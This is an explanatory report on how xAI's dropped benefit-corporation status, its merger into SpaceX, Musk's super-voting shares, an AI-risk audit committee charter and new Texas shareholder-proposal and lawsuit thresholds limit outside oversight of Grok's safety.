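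### A benefit corporation for about a year

Musk set up xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a PBC. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes xAI's purpose as creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole." Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report on its public impact.

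xAI ended this status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The change attracted little notice until CNBC reported it the following year. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI, in an earlier case than the one that went to trial in 2026. Public records do not establish why xAI made the change. Unlike OpenAI, xAI had no charity above it whose assets attorneys general had to protect.

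The lost duty was probably weak, because the public generally cannot sue to enforce it. At xAI, enforcement would have depended on Musk, his fellow directors and investors seeking a profit.

Losing the yearly report had a more practical effect. An outsider would have had to examine xAI regularly, and the public could have read the result. But the report could have focused on jobs or pollution and barely addressed whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, was safe. Public records also do not show whether xAI published a report while it had benefit status.

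### How xAI came under SpaceX

xAI bought X, Musk's social media platform, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reports that SpaceX paid entirely in stock, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. xAI's owners therefore received roughly a fifth of the combined company.

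SpaceX described both purchases as deals between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. It is unknown whether the directors on either side discussed the safety of xAI's models before they approved the merger.

Keeping xAI's benefit status would not have helped much after the merger. SpaceX would have owned xAI, so any lawsuit by xAI's shareholders would have needed the support of SpaceX, which Musk also controls.

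### Musk's voting power

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten. It can issue new Class B shares only to Musk and to certain relatives, trusts and other entities connected with him. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus, put Musk's voting power after the offering at 82.4 percent, compared with Mark Zuckerberg's 61 percent at Meta.

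The *Restated Certificate of Formation of Space Exploration Technologies Corp*, SpaceX's founding document under Texas law, lets Class B holders elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up. The board had eight members at the offering, so Class B holders could elect five. Musk's majority of the overall vote lets him choose the other three as well. If he were the only Class B holder and sold all but one of those shares, he could still elect five of the eight directors.

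Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chairman, chief executive or director, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent. He can also vote a billion Class B shares that he will fully own only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. Ann Lipton, a law professor, told The Texas Lawbook that Musk had "found a way to hack the normal rules of corporate organization." He would have a majority even without the billion shares.

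Musk can act for the shareholders without a meeting because the certificate lets the holders of enough votes approve a measure in writing, without notifying anyone else. The *Amended and Restated Bylaws of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026) also let a written election of directors replace the annual meeting. SpaceX's own documents therefore do not guarantee shareholders a meeting, though stock exchange rules may still require one.

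### A committee charter that names AI

Under SpaceX's *Audit Committee Charter*, in effect since June 11, 2026, the committee must help the board oversee risk management, "including data privacy, data security and artificial intelligence." Alphabet's board opposed a similar step at its own company. The SpaceX committee must also discuss how the company assesses and manages these risks, meet at least once a quarter and report regularly to the board. It can hire outside experts at the company's expense.

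The charter does not define AI risk, require managers to report incidents or let the committee stop a release. The committee could satisfy it by discussing how Grok handles users' data instead of the risk of losing control of a model. The committee also has many other duties, including the finances of a company that builds rockets, satellites and data centers. Its members serve at the discretion of a board that Musk elects.

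At the offering, the committee's members were Randy Glein, its chair, and Steve Jurvetson. Roelof Botha of Sequoia Capital joined days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). All three are venture investors. Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists* reports that Glein has a background in aerospace engineering and had attended SpaceX board meetings as an observer for more than 16 years. The board's other committee handles pay and nominations, and its chair, Ira Ehrenpreis, is also a director of Musk's car company, Tesla.

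SpaceX's audit committee must also review every shareholder proposal that investors properly submit for the annual meeting and recommend a response. A proposal about AI could therefore get a formal review even though Musk can defeat it in the vote, which makes the rules on who may submit proposals more important.

### The money needed to file a proposal

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1057*, which took effect in September 2025, lets listed companies restrict shareholder proposals if they opt in and either have their main office in Texas or list their shares on an approved Texas exchange. SpaceX opted in through its bylaws.

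The table compares the Texas requirements with those in federal Rule 14a-8, using the $135 offering price from SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

| | Federal rule | Texas law |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest holding for a recent investor | $25,000 for one year | $1 million, or 3% of voting shares, for six months before the meeting |
| Shares needed at $135 | 186 | 7,408 |
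| Can investors combine their holdings? | No | Yes |
| Contact with other shareholders | Not required | Must solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes |

Under the Texas law, an investor who wants SpaceX to report on how it tests Grok for dangerous abilities needs $1 million of stock to file a proposal. That is 40 times the $25,000 the federal rule requires of someone who has held stock for one year, and 500 times the $2,000 it requires after three years. But 40 people with $25,000 each could file together.

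Read literally, the law would let a SpaceX investor meet the solicitation requirement by soliciting only Musk, who would not have to agree, though that reading is untested. Musk alone holds more than the required 67 percent of the votes. All the other shareholders together hold only 17.6 percent, so an investor can't reach the threshold without approaching him. At a company without a controlling shareholder, the same requirement could mean an expensive campaign aimed at thousands of investors.

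The bylaws give Musk a separate right to put business before the annual meeting without satisfying the ownership and notice requirements that apply to other shareholders.

It is also unclear how the Texas law fits with the federal rule. An investor with $25,000 of stock could qualify under Rule 14a-8 but fail the Texas test, and SpaceX might then argue that the investor's proposal was improper under state law. If the SEC rescinds its rule, as it has proposed, this investor would have no federal right to rely on.

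### The money needed to sue

A second Texas law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29*, lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 percent of the stock, for bringing a derivative suit. SpaceX's bylaws set it at 3 percent. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* calculates that this stake was worth roughly $53 billion at the offering's valuation of about $1.77 trillion. An investor must therefore own about 53,000 times as much stock to sue on the company's behalf as to file a proposal.

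Pension officials quoted by Deminor thought that probably only Musk could meet the requirement. This may be true of single investors, but the law lets shareholders combine their holdings for a lawsuit too. Fortune (2026) put Musk's stake at 42 percent, so other investors would need about 5 percent of the stock he did not own. A few very large fund managers might hold that much together. The pension funds that sued Alphabet's leaders would have had almost no chance of reaching it.

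Shareholders who owned enough stock would still have a difficult case. The law presumes that directors acted in good faith and with adequate information. To win, shareholders must rebut one of the law's presumptions and prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. Directors who never asked whether Grok was dangerous might have been careless without doing any of these.

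The law also makes it harder to gather evidence before suing. In Texas, a listed company can refuse the kind of records request those funds used if it reasonably determines that the request is connected with a derivative suit the shareholder is expected to bring. Records requests also do not cover most emails and text messages. Shareholders can still ask a judge to order the company to produce records, and they can inspect board minutes for other proper purposes.

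### Juries, class actions and arbitration

SpaceX's bylaws waive jury trials in shareholder disputes and ban class actions, in which one investor sues on behalf of many. They send these disputes to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration in Houston if that court cannot hear them. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New Shareholder Arbitration Policy* (2026), SpaceX was the first major company to go public with an arbitration clause after the SEC issued a new policy on such clauses in September 2025.

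Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* explains that arbitration will mainly cover claims under the Securities Exchange Act, because only federal courts can hear them. It finds that the arbitration process otherwise closely resembles a federal lawsuit, including a thorough review of the arbitrators' decision. SpaceX generally pays the arbitrators' fees.

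This still does little to help someone who loses $5,000 because SpaceX misdescribed Grok's safety, since few people would hire a lawyer for a claim that small. But these terms probably matter less for AI oversight than the 3 percent requirement, because class actions mostly compensate investors for losses, while a derivative suit can change what a board has to consider, as one did at Alphabet.

### Arguments over the limits

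The sponsor of S.B. 29 argued that it would protect directors from frivolous lawsuits and attract companies to Texas. In the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), he said recent changes in Delaware had raised companies' costs and risks. Fortune reported, when SpaceX was considering the share structure, that supporters of founder control say extra votes let founders pursue a long-term plan. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) calls the criticism about shareholder protection "not wrong" but "incomplete". Investors could also read the terms before they bought the stock.

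Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, three public officials who oversee pension money, objected to the structure before the offering. They wrote in *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* that it was even more restrictive than Meta's or Alphabet's, and that public shareholders would bear most of the financial risk without a matching say. Bruce Herbert, an investment manager in Seattle, told Reuters reporters Sen, Kerber and McGee that SpaceX "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously."

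Concern about frivolous lawsuits justifies some ownership requirement, but a percentage works badly at a company as large as SpaceX. At a company worth $500 million, 3 percent is $15 million, which many pension funds could hold. At SpaceX, the same percentage blocks nearly every shareholder from suing, however strong their evidence.

The $1 million requirement for proposals is easier to defend. Large pension funds can easily meet it, and it spares the company from answering people with almost nothing invested. But it will mostly affect individuals and small religious or campaign groups, and groups like these filed many of the AI proposals at other companies.

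Stable control is a reason to give Musk ten-vote shares, but it is a poor reason to restrict shareholder proposals, because he can already defeat any of them. When a proposal doesn't reach a vote, other investors also lose a way to show how many of them are worried.

None of this shows that SpaceX wanted to avoid questions about AI. It moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, before either law existed and two years before it bought xAI. Tesla (2025) adopted the same 3 percent requirement and a jury waiver on May 15, 2025, the day after S.B. 29 took effect. This suggests Musk's companies wanted protection from shareholder lawsuits in general.

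### Whether a board has considered AI safety at xAI

Public records do not show that any question about the safety of xAI's models has reached a board. xAI was a private company before the merger, and its directors' discussions are not public. SpaceX's prospectus says that its board oversees the most significant risks and that managers are directly responsible for handling them, but this statement does not mention AI. The audit committee should have met at least once since its charter took effect, but public records do not show how much it discussed Grok, if at all.

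Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that during the offering, SOC Investment Group criticized SpaceX for not mentioning Musk's statement that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. The group wanted to know whether xAI's assets had lost value. Its complaint was not about safety work, which the departures could also weaken.

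Outside shareholders have not yet had a normal opportunity to file a proposal. To set deadlines, SpaceX's bylaws treat the 2026 annual meeting as having taken place on June 19, a week after trading began. If the 2027 meeting falls near that anniversary, shareholders must submit proposals between February 19 and March 21. The audit committee would then have to review any proposal about Grok's safety that met the requirements.
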